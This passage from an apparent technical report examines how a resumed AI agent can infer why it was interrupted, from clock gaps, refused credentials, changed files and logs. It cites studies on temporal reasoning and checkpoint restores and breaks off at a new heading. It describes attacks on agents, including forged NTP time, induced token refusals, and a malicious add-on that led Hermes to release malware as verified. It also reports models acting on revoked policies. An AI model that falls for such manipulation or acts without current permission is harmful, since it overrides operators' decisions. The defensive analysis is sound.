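The agent should also consider how many periods it compared with the gap. If it tried twenty timeouts and schedules, each with a two-minute margin, a crash could match at least one by chance up to 5.6% of the time. A match is much better evidence when the agent already had a reason to expect that period, for example because its token count was close to the quota at 22:14.

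The time at which a gap ends may be evidence only of what restarted the agent. If a scheduled job restarts failed agents at 04:14 every night, the gap after any crash the previous evening would end at 04:14. A restart at 04:14 also suggests a schedule rather than a person, unless the log uses Coordinated Universal Time and the operator is in Tokyo, where it is 13:14.

An overnight gap fits an unnoticed crash and a pause that nobody lifted equally well. A twenty-second gap is more informative, because an automatic restart can easily be that fast, but a person checking a step usually needs longer.

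Planned maintenance sometimes triggers a warning before the gap. VMClock has one flag for a clock disruption expected within about a day and another for one expected within about an hour. If the harness recorded the one-hour flag at 22:10, maintenance becomes more likely. However, a live migration normally interrupts a virtual machine only briefly, so it would not by itself explain a six-hour gap.

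### How well language models use elapsed time

Accurate clocks help only if the model uses them. Three studies have tested whether language models act on elapsed time, but none asked a model why a gap had occurred.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether models recognize when information has gone stale. They wrote 76 scenarios, ranging from archival records to stock markets. In a typical conversation, the model looks something up with a tool, and the user later asks a question that the old result might still answer. The researchers made three versions of each conversation, with different delays before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should use the tool again or answer directly. The researchers then tested 18 models on the 3,016 cases in which the judgement was clear.

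The score averages a model's success on the two kinds of case, so guessing gives 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, no model exceeded 65%. Most models simply used tools more often when they had timestamps, even in cases where people preferred a direct answer.

Difficulty with subtraction does not seem to be the main reason, because giving the models the elapsed time directly hardly helped. Cheng and colleagues also found that Qwen3 models mentioned timestamps in fewer than 4% of the written reasoning samples they examined. Models used tools more often in longer conversations, which suggests that they used the number of turns to estimate how old their information was. An agent that does this might trust old information too much when it resumes a short conversation after a long interruption.

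A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little to no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini considerably, and training on such decisions greatly improved the smaller open models that received it.

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) describes an experiment in which two copies of a model negotiated a job offer within 240, 300 or 360 seconds, without access to a clock. In one condition, the models were told the time limit only at the start. In the other, they were also told the remaining time at every turn. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations in the first condition and 97 of 300 in the second. When the limit was a number of turns instead, it reached a deal at least 98% of the time, so its low rates under time limits were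 not due to an inability to negotiate.

Urging the models to act because the deadline was approaching, without giving a number, worked even better than the countdown. Telling models to track the time themselves had mixed results in follow-up tests in May 2026. The share of deals closed rose from 1.7% to 35.7% for GPT-5.1-chat-latest and from 43.3% to 55.7% for GPT-4.1, but fell from 16.3% to 14.3% for GPT-5-mini. The countdown brought a statistically significant improvement in five of the ten model configurations in the main comparison, and several of the others closed almost no deals with or without it. Sehgal and colleagues had no human negotiators for comparison.

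The third study is closest to a resuming agent's situation. *ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) gave a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, descriptions of situations such as a cached file, a background job or an idle session. The model had to choose an action, such as reusing the file or fetching a new one, and the right choice depended on how much time had passed. Without training, it chose correctly in about 37% of cases, whether or not the prompt gave the elapsed time. After training with the elapsed time in the prompt, it chose correctly in 98.9% of cases.

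Siavoshian and colleagues also trained a version that received the elapsed time as a number fed directly into the model's internal computations, and it reached 93%. It scored only 51% on questions that were just about whether a quota had reset, a condition that had appeared in its training only in combination with others. Because a few lines of ordinary code solve every item in the test, the researchers recommend code for such simple checks. A harness could calculate the gap and compare it with known timeouts before giving either to the model.

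Newer models may do better. But recognizing that a file is out of date is simpler than explaining a gap, and most of the models in these studies had trouble using time even for simple decisions.

### Forged clocks and independent ones

Anyone with the right privileges on the agent's machine can set its wall clock, and a remote attacker may be able to change it indirectly. Most computers correct their clocks with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). Basic NTP does not authenticate the server's replies, so an attacker on the network path can alter them. Many NTP programs accept a large correction just after they start, which may be when a resuming agent reads the clock.

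A false correction of six hours moves the wall clock but leaves the monotonic and boot-time clocks almost unchanged. If a host freezes a virtual machine for six hours, the machine's clocks can show the same pattern once its wall clock has synchronized again. The agent cannot distinguish the two cases from its local clocks alone.

Linux also lets a privileged user give a container its own monotonic and boot-time clocks. In an example from the Linux man-pages' *time_namespaces(7)*, a machine that has been running for about 21 hours appears from inside to have been running for more than a week. The user cannot alter the wall clock this way, and has to choose the offsets before the first process enters the container. An agent can read the two offsets in a system file, and both are normally zero. Linux introduced the feature to keep clocks consistent when a container moves to another machine or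 resumes from a checkpoint, so a non-zero offset may be a sign of either event and need not mean deception.

Timestamps in a prompt are easier to forge because they are only text. Anyone who can edit the saved conversation can change them, and a user might type a false one in the same format. Siavoshian and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong time by giving their trained model the elapsed time from a different example. When the wrong time called for a different action that was among the choices, the model chose that action about nine times out of ten. They altered the internal number rather than the prompt, but a model that relies on written timestamps could be misled in the same way.

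Network Time Security, a 2020 extension to NTP, makes attacks on network time harder by letting a computer verify that a reply came from the intended server. An attacker can still delay messages, but this can shift the calculated time by at most half the round trip, so a six-hour error would require a round trip of at least twelve hours. The extension doesn't help if the server's time is wrong or the attacker controls the agent's machine.

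The agent can also compare its clock with services run by different operators. Web servers usually include the date in their replies, and an encrypted connection protects it in transit. If the database, a code host and an unrelated website all give 04:14, a forger would need control of all three or of a proxy that handles the agent's traffic. The database may also have recorded the agent's last write by its own clock, which helps date the start of the gap. If that record also shows 22:14, the six hours did pass, and a false correction to the wall clock is no longer a good explanation for the gap.

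### Duration and intent

Suppose the clocks agree and the agent in the database migration was interrupted for 5 hours 43 minutes. The gap could have occurred because an operator cancelled the migration and the agent was automatically restarted anyway, or because an operator meant to be back in ten minutes and forgot.

The length of an interruption does not show how long anyone meant it to last. A long gap is not evidence that the owner has given up on the task, and a short one is not evidence that someone has reviewed and approved the work.

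## Refused or changed credentials: what the protocols disclose

Most credentials can stop working either because someone revokes them or because they expire, and the usual error messages do not distinguish the two cases. A credential that worked at 22:14 and fails at 04:14 is therefore not necessarily better evidence of a decision than a long gap or a silent monitor. How much an agent can infer from the refusal depends mainly on how long the credential should have lasted.

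### Tokens, keys and certificates

Many services use OAuth 2.0, a standard that gives a program limited access to someone's data without that person's password. *RFC 6749 OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012) describes two kinds of token. The program sends an access token with each request to the service that holds the data. This token grants certain permissions, called its scope, for a limited time. A refresh token usually lasts longer, and the program sends it only to the authorization server, which issues new access tokens in return.

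A program usually cannot interpret the string of an access or refresh token, so an agent usually cannot tell from it when the token expires. Hardt recommends that the authorization server give an access token's lifetime, in seconds, when issuing it. The agent can use this only if the harness saved the lifetime and the time of issue.

An API key is a fixed string that usually works until someone deletes or replaces it. A certificate is a signed file that ties a name to a cryptographic key and contains an expiry date.

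### What the error codes cover

When a service rejects an access token, the standard error code is invalid_token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines this code to cover tokens that are expired, revoked, malformed or invalid for other reasons. When the authorization server rejects a refresh token, the code is invalid_grant, which covers tokens that are expired, revoked or belong to a different program.

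The server may add an explanation. Jones and Hardt's example is "The access token expired", which, if genuine, would tell the agent why its token was refused. But the explanation is optional and often doesn't identify the cause. According to Oracle's *RESTlets and REST Web Services Authentication Errors*, the text is "Invalid login attempt" whether the token is expired, revoked, malformed or invalid. WorkOS's *What invalid_grant actually means, provider by provider* (2026) quotes another message, "Token has been expired or revoked", and warns that Google, Microsoft, Slack and three other providers each use invalid_grant differently.

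Other responses are more specific:

| Response | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Status 401 without an error code | The request carried no credential | Whether the harness lost the credential or somebody removed it |
| invalid_token | The service rejected this access token | Expiry, revocation, damage to the token or another fault |
| insufficient_scope | The request needs more permissions than the token carries | Whether the token ever carried them |
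| invalid_grant | The authorization server rejected the refresh token | Expiry, revocation or use by the wrong program |
| invalid_client | The program failed to prove its identity | Whether somebody changed its registration or the harness sent the wrong secret |

After a restart, a 401 response with no error details may mean that the harness never loaded the token, since some harnesses lose launch settings when they resume. In that case, the error is a result of the restart and isn't evidence that anyone wanted to cut off the agent's access.

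### Why the reason is missing

A service that cannot check a token itself can look it up with the authorization server. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) specifies the response, whose only required field is "active", set to true or false. For an inactive token, the authorization server should return false and nothing else, whether the token expired, was revoked, never existed, or is one the service has no right to look up.

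Richer's reason is that a fuller answer would disclose too much of the authorization server's internal state to a third party. He also describes attackers who submit many possible tokens to find a valid one. If the server distinguished expired tokens from unknown ones, they would learn which strings had once been genuine. The word "revoked" could warn a thief that someone had noticed the theft. An honest agent and a thief may hold the same string, so the server cannot safely give the agent an explanation it would withhold from the thief.

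The database in the migration example may therefore be unable to explain to the agent why the write token was not valid. If it looked up the token and received only "false", it had no further detail to include in an error message. The reason, if anyone recorded it, is probably in the authorization server's logs, which an operator might be able to read.

### Standards that carry a reason

Certificates can be more informative, because under RFC 5280, the 2008 internet standard for certificates, an issuer can publish a signed list of those it has revoked, with a reason code for each. The reasons include a compromised key, a change of affiliation, replacement by a newer certificate and a withdrawn privilege. Another code, certificateHold, marks a hold that the issuer can later lift or turn into a permanent revocation.

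If a service refuses an agent's certificate, the agent may be able to download the certificate revocation list and look for its own entry. A reason code for replacement would suggest routine renewal, and a code for a hold would at least show that the issuer had not yet made the revocation final. But reason codes are optional, the latest list may predate the revocation, and a reason for revoking a certificate may not be a reason for stopping a task. For example, an issuer may put a certificate on hold because it suspects the key was stolen, without knowing that the agent is running a migration.

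The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) is a standard for messages that notify one system of changes in another, such as the end of a user's session or a change to a credential. The OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, published the final version in September 2025 (Tulshibagwale, *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!*, 2025).

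A CAEP message can contain the time of the event, the party that initiated it, and separate explanations for administrators and users. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP-Spec* (2025) normally makes all of these fields optional. A 2024 draft from the foundation allowed four values for the initiating party: an administrator, a user, a policy or a system. These fields would give a resuming agent much of the information it needs about a refusal, but "administrator" doesn't identify the person or show whether they meant to pause the work or stop it.

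An agent would not normally see such a message. In one of the OpenID Foundation's samples, an identity provider notifies a service provider that a policy ended a user's session. The foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) likewise describes sharing events between "cooperating peers". An agent is usually a client of such systems, not one of the peers. It would learn the reason only if the service passed it on or the harness's developers had arranged to receive the messages. The database could therefore record that an administrator ended the session while the agent received only `invalid_token`.

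### Expiry against revocation

Since the agent rarely receives the reason, the best test is to compare the credential's age with its intended lifetime.

Suppose the authorization server issued the migration's write token at 22:00 with a lifetime of one hour. By 04:14 the token had expired more than five hours earlier. The database would refuse it whether the process had crashed, an operator had cancelled the migration, or the machine had been under maintenance, so the refusal doesn't help distinguish these causes. Such cases are probably common, because Jones and Hardt recommend lifetimes of an hour or less to limit the damage from a leaked token.

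Now suppose the token had a life of 30 days and the server issued it two days before the interruption. It should have worked for about another four weeks. If the harness recorded the dates correctly, ordinary expiry is no longer an explanation, and the refusal suggests that someone or some policy acted. But the action need not have had anything to do with the migration, and there may have been no action at all:

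- **Scheduled rotation.** Many organizations replace credentials at fixed intervals, and the old token may stop working as soon as the new one exists.
- **Automatic leak response.** A scanner may have found the token in a log or a public code repository and revoked it. The agent might have written it there itself.
- **Account change.** According to the IETF's *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, servers may revoke refresh tokens automatically when someone changes a password or logs out. The owner may not have realized that this would cut off the agent.
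- **Unpaid bill.** A provider may suspend a whole account when a payment fails.
- **Outage of the identity service.** The database may be refusing valid tokens because it cannot check them.
- **Old token in a restored checkpoint.** The harness may have replaced the token after it saved the checkpoint, in which case a valid token exists but the resumed agent does not have it.

An operator who wanted to halt the migration could have caused the same refusal. If agents throughout the organization lost access at the same time, an outage or an unpaid bill is more likely. If only this token failed, the cause is more likely to concern the token, the agent or the task.

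### Refusals that the interruption causes

An interruption can also cause a refusal. The clearest example is refresh token rotation, in which the authorization server issues a new refresh token each time the program uses the old one. Suppose the harness saves a checkpoint at 22:14 that contains refresh token A. At 22:25 it exchanges A for a new access token and refresh token B, and the server invalidates A. The process crashes at 22:31. When the harness restores the checkpoint, it no longer has B, so it sends A again and the server refuses it.

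The authorization server treats this as possible theft, because the rightful program should have discarded the token and the server cannot determine whether the program or a thief sent it. Under the IETF's procedure, the server therefore revokes B as well. The resumed agent receives invalid_grant, although nobody has made a decision about the agent.

The IETF requires refresh token rotation for programs that cannot keep a secret, such as apps on a user's own device, unless the server ties each token to one copy of the program. According to Django OAuth Toolkit's *RFC 9700 Security Best Current Practice*, the toolkit rotates refresh tokens by default, but revokes all the related tokens after a replay only if the operator turns that option on.

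This makes it risky to try old tokens just to see whether they work. If a second process had been using B, the resumed agent's attempt with A would have cut that process off too, and the agent would have created some of the evidence it was trying to interpret.

The IETF recommends that refresh tokens expire when a program has not used them for some time, and lets each server set the period. An agent that resumes after several weeks may therefore find that its refresh token has expired simply because it was not running.

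A restart in another location could also trigger a revocation. In the OpenID Foundation's sample message, the reason given to the user is an access attempt from multiple regions. If a cloud provider restarted an agent in a different country after a crash, a similar policy might end its session, and the agent might mistake the revocation for the cause of the interruption.

### Losing write access but keeping read access

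In the database migration, the agent can still read but not write. This makes an unpaid bill or the closure of the whole account less likely, since either would normally end both kinds of access. A complete outage of the identity service is also less likely, unless the database can check the read token without that service or is still relying on an earlier check.

If the write token stops working while the read token still works, what the agent can infer depends on their lifetimes. If the server issued both on the same day with a 30-day lifetime, something other than scheduled expiry caused the difference. If the write token had a lifetime of one hour and the read token 30 days, the shorter lifetime is enough to explain it. An organization may well give a shorter lifetime to the token that can do more damage.

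The error code is also evidence. If the agent used a single token for reading and writing, an insufficient_scope error would mean that the database accepted the token as valid but the token didn't cover writing. An invalid_token error counts somewhat against maintenance as the explanation, because a database under maintenance would more likely accept the token and reject the write with an error about its own state.

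Someone could also have removed write access deliberately. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes an access-control system for agents in which reading, writing and creating usually require separate permissions, and a user can remove any one of them from a dashboard. An operator who removed write access may have wanted the agent to inspect the database and report on it, or may have been handing the migration to somebody else. An administrator reducing unnecessary permissions across the organization would have left the agent in the same position.

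### What a working credential does not show

If the write token still worked, that would be only weak evidence that the agent is allowed to continue. An operator can cancel a task without changing any credential, as when a user interrupts OpenAI's Codex in the middle of a turn. The operator may also have left the token active because another agent needs it.

A revoked token can also keep working for a time. Richer allows a service to reuse an earlier answer from the authorization server until that answer expires, so a successful write at 22:25 does not prove that the token was still valid at 22:20. If a service checks only a token's signature and expiry date, a revoked token may work until that date.

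Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish what an agent can invoke from what it is allowed to do. In their example, an assistant prepares a report and queues it for delivery. If someone withdraws approval while the message is waiting, the assistant may still have a working mail tool but no longer has permission to send the report. They also point out that permission at one step does not carry over to the next, so an agent with access to a document may not be allowed to pass it on.

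Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that lets a shared agent keep its access as long as at least one independent chain of authorization remains valid. In such a system, the person who requested the migration could have withdrawn consent while someone else's grant kept the agent's access open.

### Revoked entries in an agent's memory

An agent might instead look for its permission in its own memory. Many agents store facts and rules between sessions in a separate memory system, which retrieves entries that seem relevant to a question. Some of these systems mark outdated entries as revoked and keep them for audits.

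In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether the mark makes any difference. They gave five memory systems a revoked policy and its replacement, asked each system an ordinary question, and passed the retrieved entries to a language model that chose between a safe and an unsafe action. In one scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release, and the new policy forbade it. The main experiment covered nine scenarios and nine models, with ten trials of each combination.

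Two of the systems returned the revoked policy along with its replacement. Graphiti did so by default, and mem0 did so when the researchers switched off its filter for expired entries. Both ranked the revoked policy above the current one in every scenario. The models took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43%. Rates for individual models ranged from 15% to 60%, with no clear relation to capability.

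The models received only the text of each policy, without its date or status, so they could not reliably tell which policy was current. Telling them to disregard superseded facts reduced unsafe actions only to 37%. When the researchers limited retrieval to entries not marked as superseded, the models took no unsafe actions. The problem therefore lies mostly in what the memory system passes to the model.

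The failure is not universal. When the researchers wrote the revocation directly into the systems, mem0's default settings withheld the old policy, and langmem and cognee deleted it. But when they described the revocation only in ordinary text, those three never recorded it. Graphiti recorded it in four of the nine scenarios. The fifth system, Zep, recorded it in six but did not pass the status on to the application.

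An entry's position in the search results does not indicate its age. An early version of Shen and colleagues' filter used this order to decide which of two conflicting policies to withhold. With a memory system that supplied no dates, the filter kept the revoked policy and withheld the current one, which raised the unsafe rate from 0% to 100%.

None of the agents in this study had been interrupted, and the revoked policies were general rules, not permissions for one task. But a resumed agent could have the same difficulty when it searches its memory for permission to write to the database. It might find last week's approval and no sign that someone withdrew it yesterday. The stored approval is good evidence that someone gave permission, but much weaker evidence that the permission still holds.

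### Forged and induced refusals

An attacker who redirects the agent's traffic to a false server can answer every request with invalid_token. Jones and Hardt require programs to verify the server's certificate before they send a token, mainly because the false server could otherwise steal it. Anyone who holds a token of this kind can use it. An agent that skips the check might therefore receive a false refusal and give away a working token in the same exchange.

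The check does not protect against a proxy that the agent's machine trusts. Some companies install their own certificate on every machine so that a proxy can decrypt and inspect traffic. Whoever controls the proxy can replace the database's answer with a refusal, or return a success message for a write that never reached the database.

It may be easier to induce a genuine refusal than to forge one. Someone who can edit the harness's files could change one character of the saved token, and the real database would then return invalid_token. A thief with an old refresh token could send it to the authorization server, which would then revoke the current one. In both cases the refusal comes from the real service over a secure connection, but no operator has withdrawn the agent's access.

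### What a refusal cannot support

Suppose the agent in the database migration confirms that its write token should have had four weeks left and that the refusal is genuine. It still doesn't know when the token stopped working. The revocation may have come at 22:20 and led to the interruption, or at midnight, when an operator found a crashed process and withdrew the agent's access as a precaution. The agent would need a record from the authorization server to find out.

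Even when an operator revokes a token deliberately, they may not intend to stop the task. They may have revoked the token because it leaked, and may expect the agent to continue with a new one.

Jones and Hardt allow a program that receives invalid_token to request a new access token and try again. This rule governs how software may use the protocol and doesn't mean that the database's owner consents. If the authorization server grants the request, the agent will have a working token but still won't know whether anyone wants the migration to continue.

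## Files that changed during the gap

The agent in the database migration found a changed configuration file as well as a refused token. Some traces in files, such as a document that breaks off mid-line, show how a program ended. Others, such as a new modification time, show what happened to the files around then or later, and may be unrelated to the interruption.

### Half-written files and leftover locks

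A program often writes a large file to disk in pieces. If the program ends before writing them all, the file may be incomplete, so a table export with 40,000 of its 100,000 rows suggests that the exporting program ended abruptly. Many programs avoid this by writing a temporary file and renaming it once it is complete. An interruption then leaves the old version intact, with the temporary file beside it.

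A full disk or a broken download can also cut a file short while the program keeps running. A tool's error message doesn't show whether the file changed, as Zhang and Liu (2026) point out in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*.

A lock file is a file that a program creates to stop other programs from using the same data, and normally deletes when it finishes. Git, the version-control system that most software projects use, creates one while it updates its list of tracked files. If an interruption stops Git during that update, the lock file remains and later Git commands may fail.

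A leftover lock file shows that the program that created it did not finish normally, and the file's modification time shows roughly when that program was running. Some programs also write their process ID into the file. If no running process has that ID, the program has ended. If one does, the lock may still be in use, perhaps by another agent that has taken over the task. After a reboot, though, an unrelated program may have received the same ID.

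### Clean-shutdown marks in PostgreSQL

Some programs leave a record when they shut down normally. PostgreSQL, a database system, keeps the server's state in a file named pg_control and reads it at start-up. According to interdb.jp's *Database Recovery in PostgreSQL*, the server starts normally if the state is "shut down". If the state is "in production", the previous run did not end with a normal shutdown, so the server repairs its data by replaying a log of recent changes.

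The server writes "shut down" only at the end of an orderly exit. A bug that crashes the server, a power cut and an administrator's SIGKILL all prevent that write and leave "in production" in the file, so this value gives a likelihood ratio of about 1 between any two of them. The RUNNING status that Agno's killed process left in its database is ambiguous in the same way.

Even a documented way of shutting down PostgreSQL can leave no sign that the shutdown was deliberate. In an immediate shutdown, the server tells its child processes to quit, kills any that remain after five seconds, and exits without the normal shutdown work. The next start goes through recovery, just as after a crash. PostgreSQL's manual recommends this method only for emergencies, but an operator might well count a migration that is destroying data as one.

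A 2001 message on PostgreSQL's developer mailing list includes the start-up reports from before and after a developer killed the server with SIGKILL. According to the first report, the system "was shut down at" 18:52:58, and according to the second, it "was interrupted at" 22:27:00. Both reports list the same last recovery point, flagged as an orderly shutdown, because the killed server had not written a newer one. Anyone who checked only that flag would have wrongly concluded that the killed server had shut down normally.

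If such a report gives the time as 22:05, the server was running then and may have continued for some time afterwards. Tom Lane, a PostgreSQL developer, later changed the wording to "last known up at" because the reported time is not the exact time of the interruption.

pganalyze's *S3*, a guide to these messages, lists a more informative one, "database system shutdown was interrupted". It means that an orderly shutdown had begun but did not finish. This could happen if a machine is rebooting and kills programs that take too long to exit.

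A missing mark can also be a false alarm. In *recovery getting interrupted is not so unusual as it used to be* (Fujii and Haas, 2010), Haas reported that he had properly shut down a standby server, which keeps a copy of the main database, but the message at its next startup was that it had been "interrupted". Fujii proposed a separate status for this case.

If the mark is present, it is strong evidence that neither a power cut nor a SIGKILL stopped that server. It is consistent with both an overnight update and an operator's decision to halt the work. It applies only to the database server, and the agent's harness may have stopped at a different time and for a different reason, unless both ran on a machine that shut down as a whole.

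### Modification times, hashes and version history

Modification times, content hashes and version history help the agent work out what happened to its files, but none of them is good evidence on all three points in the table.

| Trace | When the change happened | What changed | Who changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modification time | The latest change only, if the clock was right and nobody reset the time | No information | No information |
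| Hash saved earlier | Between saving the hash and checking it | Whether the content differs, but not how | No information |
| Git commit | A date taken from the committing computer | The exact lines | A name taken from that computer's settings |

Ordinary work can make a modification time misleading. A plain copy of a file normally gets the time of copying, but many backup and synchronization tools preserve the original time. If someone used such a tool during the gap to restore last month's configuration, the file would have changed but would still carry last month's date. Conversely, when a user switches to another version of a project in Git, the files that differ are rewritten and get the current time, although nobody has edited them.

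On Linux, a file's owner can also deliberately set its modification time to any date with one command. Another user who can write to both the file and its folder can replace the file with their own copy and set that copy's date. Linux also keeps a change time, which updates whenever the file's content or attributes change. Ordinary commands cannot set it to a chosen date. If the modification time is 22:20 and the change time is 03:10, something affected the file at 03:10, though perhaps only its permissions changed. An administrator can forge even the change time by first resetting the system clock.

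An independent operating system record of every write would be a better check. Heinzl and Nissl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how intrusion detectors use time, explain that rewriting a file's modification time does not alter such a record, so a mismatch between the two may reveal the forgery. They warn that clock errors, mistaken identity and harmless operations that preserve timestamps can also produce a mismatch. A forger can also invent times that are consistent with one another.

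When two events are timestamped by different clocks, their order is certain only if the timestamps differ by more than the clocks' possible errors added together. In the migration, six minutes separate log entry 412 from the change to the configuration file. If the file is on a network drive whose clock may be off by four minutes, and the log's clock may be off by three, the agent cannot be sure that the edit came after the entry.

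A hash, a short string calculated from a file's content, avoids the problem of dates. Changing a single character in the file produces a different hash. If the harness saves a list of files with their hashes (a manifest), the agent can recalculate the hashes when it resumes and find every listed file whose content has changed.

A manifest detects changes only in the files it lists. A script that someone added to the workspace at 02:00 has no entry, so the agent must also compare the manifest's file names with those now in the folder. If the harness saved the manifest at 22:00 and the agent kept working until 22:31, the agent's own edits from those 31 minutes will appear among the differences. Schneider, Wolf and Freiling (2020), in *Tampering with digital evidence is hard*, add that somebody may change a file before the first hash exists, or change both the file and the saved hash. A manifest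 is therefore safer on a machine that the agent's machine cannot write to.

Git can show which lines changed, and a commit (a saved set of changes) comes with a message. A message such as "turn off writes until the backup is checked" explains the edit and may hint at why the agent was interrupted. But Git takes the name and date from the computer that makes the commit, and whoever uses that computer can set both to anything. A cryptographic signature makes the name harder to forge. If an agent commits with its user's settings, its own work will also appear under the user's name. If nobody committed the change, Git can show how the file differs from the last commit, but not who edited it.

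### Mistaking its own edits for someone else's

The most misleading edit may be the agent's own. Suppose a harness restores the migration agent's conversation to 22:14 but leaves the workspace as it was at 22:31. The agent then finds seventeen minutes of its own changes that the conversation doesn't record. The files no longer match the saved hashes and have recent modification times, so the changes look like someone else's work. If the harness instead restores the files and keeps the conversation, the conversation includes a correction that is no longer in the file, and the agent may conclude that somebody reversed it.

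Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, studied how often restoring a checkpoint produces such mismatches. They tested five systems:

- **LangGraph and CrewAI**, two frameworks for building agents, save the conversation and the progress of the task, but not the files in the workspace.
- **Cline**, a coding agent, saves the workspace after edits and terminal commands. The user can restore the files, the task history or both.
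- **Hermes**, a general-purpose agent, restores the files from a chosen checkpoint but takes back only the latest turn of the conversation.
- **E2B**, a service that runs agents in isolated cloud environments, saves the files and memory of the whole environment together.

The researchers ran 347 tasks from two benchmarks on each system, for a total of 1,735 executions, all with the language model DeepSeek-v4. The tasks included software engineering, system configuration and database queries. After each execution, the researchers restored a randomly chosen checkpoint with the system's own mechanism and looked for mismatches. They counted only those that could affect the task's outcome, as judged by a language model before the restore.

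In 67% of executions, something the checkpoint did not cover ended up different from how it was when the system saved the checkpoint. This never happened with E2B. In 28%, the saved parts came from different moments, such as a conversation from after a test and files from before the correction being tested. All 489 of these cases involved Hermes or Cline and made up about 70% of those two systems' executions.

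Repeating the work after a restore gave a different result in 68% of executions, so an agent cannot reliably identify its own earlier edits by redoing the task and comparing the results.

These figures describe restores that the researchers triggered on purpose at random points. A harness that always resumes from the latest checkpoint should usually lose less work and so create fewer mismatches. Wu and colleagues did not test whether a model would blame someone else for its own forgotten edits, so it is unknown how often agents make that mistake.

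An attacker can create a mismatch between an agent's record and its files without forging anything. In one demonstration, a malicious add-on instructed Hermes to remove malware from a project, scan the cleaned files and then fetch a file from an invalid location. The fetch caused an error, so the user restored the checkpoint from before the clean-up. This brought back the malware but left the successful scan in the agent's record, and the agent released the infected project as verified.

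Some systems keep snapshots that could help identify the agent's own edits. Cline and Hermes store theirs in a separate Git repository, and Cline links each snapshot to a position in the task history. If an unfamiliar edit first appears in the snapshot that followed one of the agent's own commands, the agent probably made it, although a person could have saved the file at about the same time. Hermes's record is less complete because, by default, it leaves out files larger than 10 MB and keeps at most 20 snapshots per project.

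A log of the agent's own actions helps too, but an interruption can fall between an action and its log entry. Wu and colleagues tested logging before and after the action in 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources. Recovery wrongly repeated or skipped an action in 90 workflows when the action came first and in 93 when the log entry came first. In the migration, the database may therefore contain changes that the agent made but never logged.

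### Experiments with forged evidence

Changing one timestamp takes seconds, but faking a whole event is much harder because most events leave traces in several places. In *Controlled experiments in digital evidence tampering*, Freiling and Hösch (2018) asked graduate students to alter a copy of a disk so that it looked as if someone had visited a website and downloaded images. The forgers spent an average of almost nine hours each. The students then examined a mixture of forged and genuine disks. They identified every forgery, and detecting one took less time than making it.

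The only wrong verdict was on a genuine disk. In *How Trustworthy Is Digital Evidence?*, a talk about the study, Hosch explained that one student had spent longer than almost anyone else on the analysis, found log files in which time synchronization was off, and took this for a sign of forgery. The cause was not tampering, but the researchers never found out what it was. An agent that searches its workspace for long enough will probably also find something it cannot explain.

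Schneider, Wolf and Freiling had students plant traces of a network connection in a copy of a computer's main memory, which took them more than fifteen hours on average. Schneider, Düsel and colleagues (2022), in *Prudent design principles for digital tampering experiments*, reversed the original task by having students remove the traces of a website visit. In both projects, professionals also examined the forgeries during competitions at forensics conferences.

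| Forgers' task | Who examined the results | Forgeries detected | Originals recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a website visit to a disk | Students | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Add a network connection to a memory copy | Students | 8 of 10 | 12 of 12 |
| Add a network connection to a memory copy | Professionals | 75 of 91 | 84 of 92 |
| Remove a website visit from a disk | Students | 20 of 31 | 12 of 12 |
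| Remove a website visit, with clearer instructions | Students | 19 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Remove a website visit from a disk | Professionals | 34 of 54 | 30 of 47 |

In the table, professionals judged 82% of the forged memory copies and 9% of the originals to be forgeries, which gives that verdict a likelihood ratio of about 9. For the removed website visits, the figures were 63% and 36%, a ratio of only about 1.7. The professionals worked under time pressure and some teams guessed, so a careful examination might do better. The groups were too small and too different to establish that removing traces is easier than adding them.

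An agent would probably do worse than the students, who knew that some of the material was forged and could spend hours on a complete copy of a disk or memory. A resuming agent usually isn't warned about forgery and may see only its workspace.

These forgers worked on copies, where they could change any data without leaving traces of their tools. In *Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering for Improved Digital Forensic Event Reconstruction*, Vanini and colleagues (2025) gave ten students a running Windows computer and asked them to reverse the apparent order of an email and a download. Tampering on a running machine leaves traces, such as a record that someone used an editing tool. One student kept deleting these traces and found that each deletion created new ones. Another accidentally gave every timestamp the same value. The study did not measure how many of the forgeries an examiner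 would have detected.

Several students decided not to alter the email because the mail server might hold a genuine copy. Vanini and colleagues conclude that evidence is harder to forge if it has copies elsewhere or links to many other records. A resuming agent can therefore compare its files with a copy on a code host, which an intruder on the agent's machine may be unable to change. The researchers also warn that strange timestamps can be innocent. A date of 1 January 1970, for example, may only mean that a program never set the time.

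### The configuration file in the migration

Suppose Git shows a one-line change to the migration's configuration file that turns off writing to the database. An operator may have made the change to halt the migration, but the agent itself or a scheduled job could also have made it. Even if an operator made it, they may have only wanted to protect the database during a backup and planned to allow writing again an hour later. The edit also may not have caused the interruption, because the process may have run out of memory before the new setting took effect.

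If the file had not changed, the agent would have learned little about what anyone wanted. An operator can kill a process or cancel a job without touching the workspace, and someone may have read every file in it without changing any modification times.

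## Gaps in logs and bare exit codes

The migration agent's log has nothing between 22:14 and 04:14. The obvious explanation is that the agent was not running, but it may also have written entries that never reached the file or were later lost. The old process's exit code, a number left behind when a process ends, may help explain the gap if another program recorded it.

### What makes a gap

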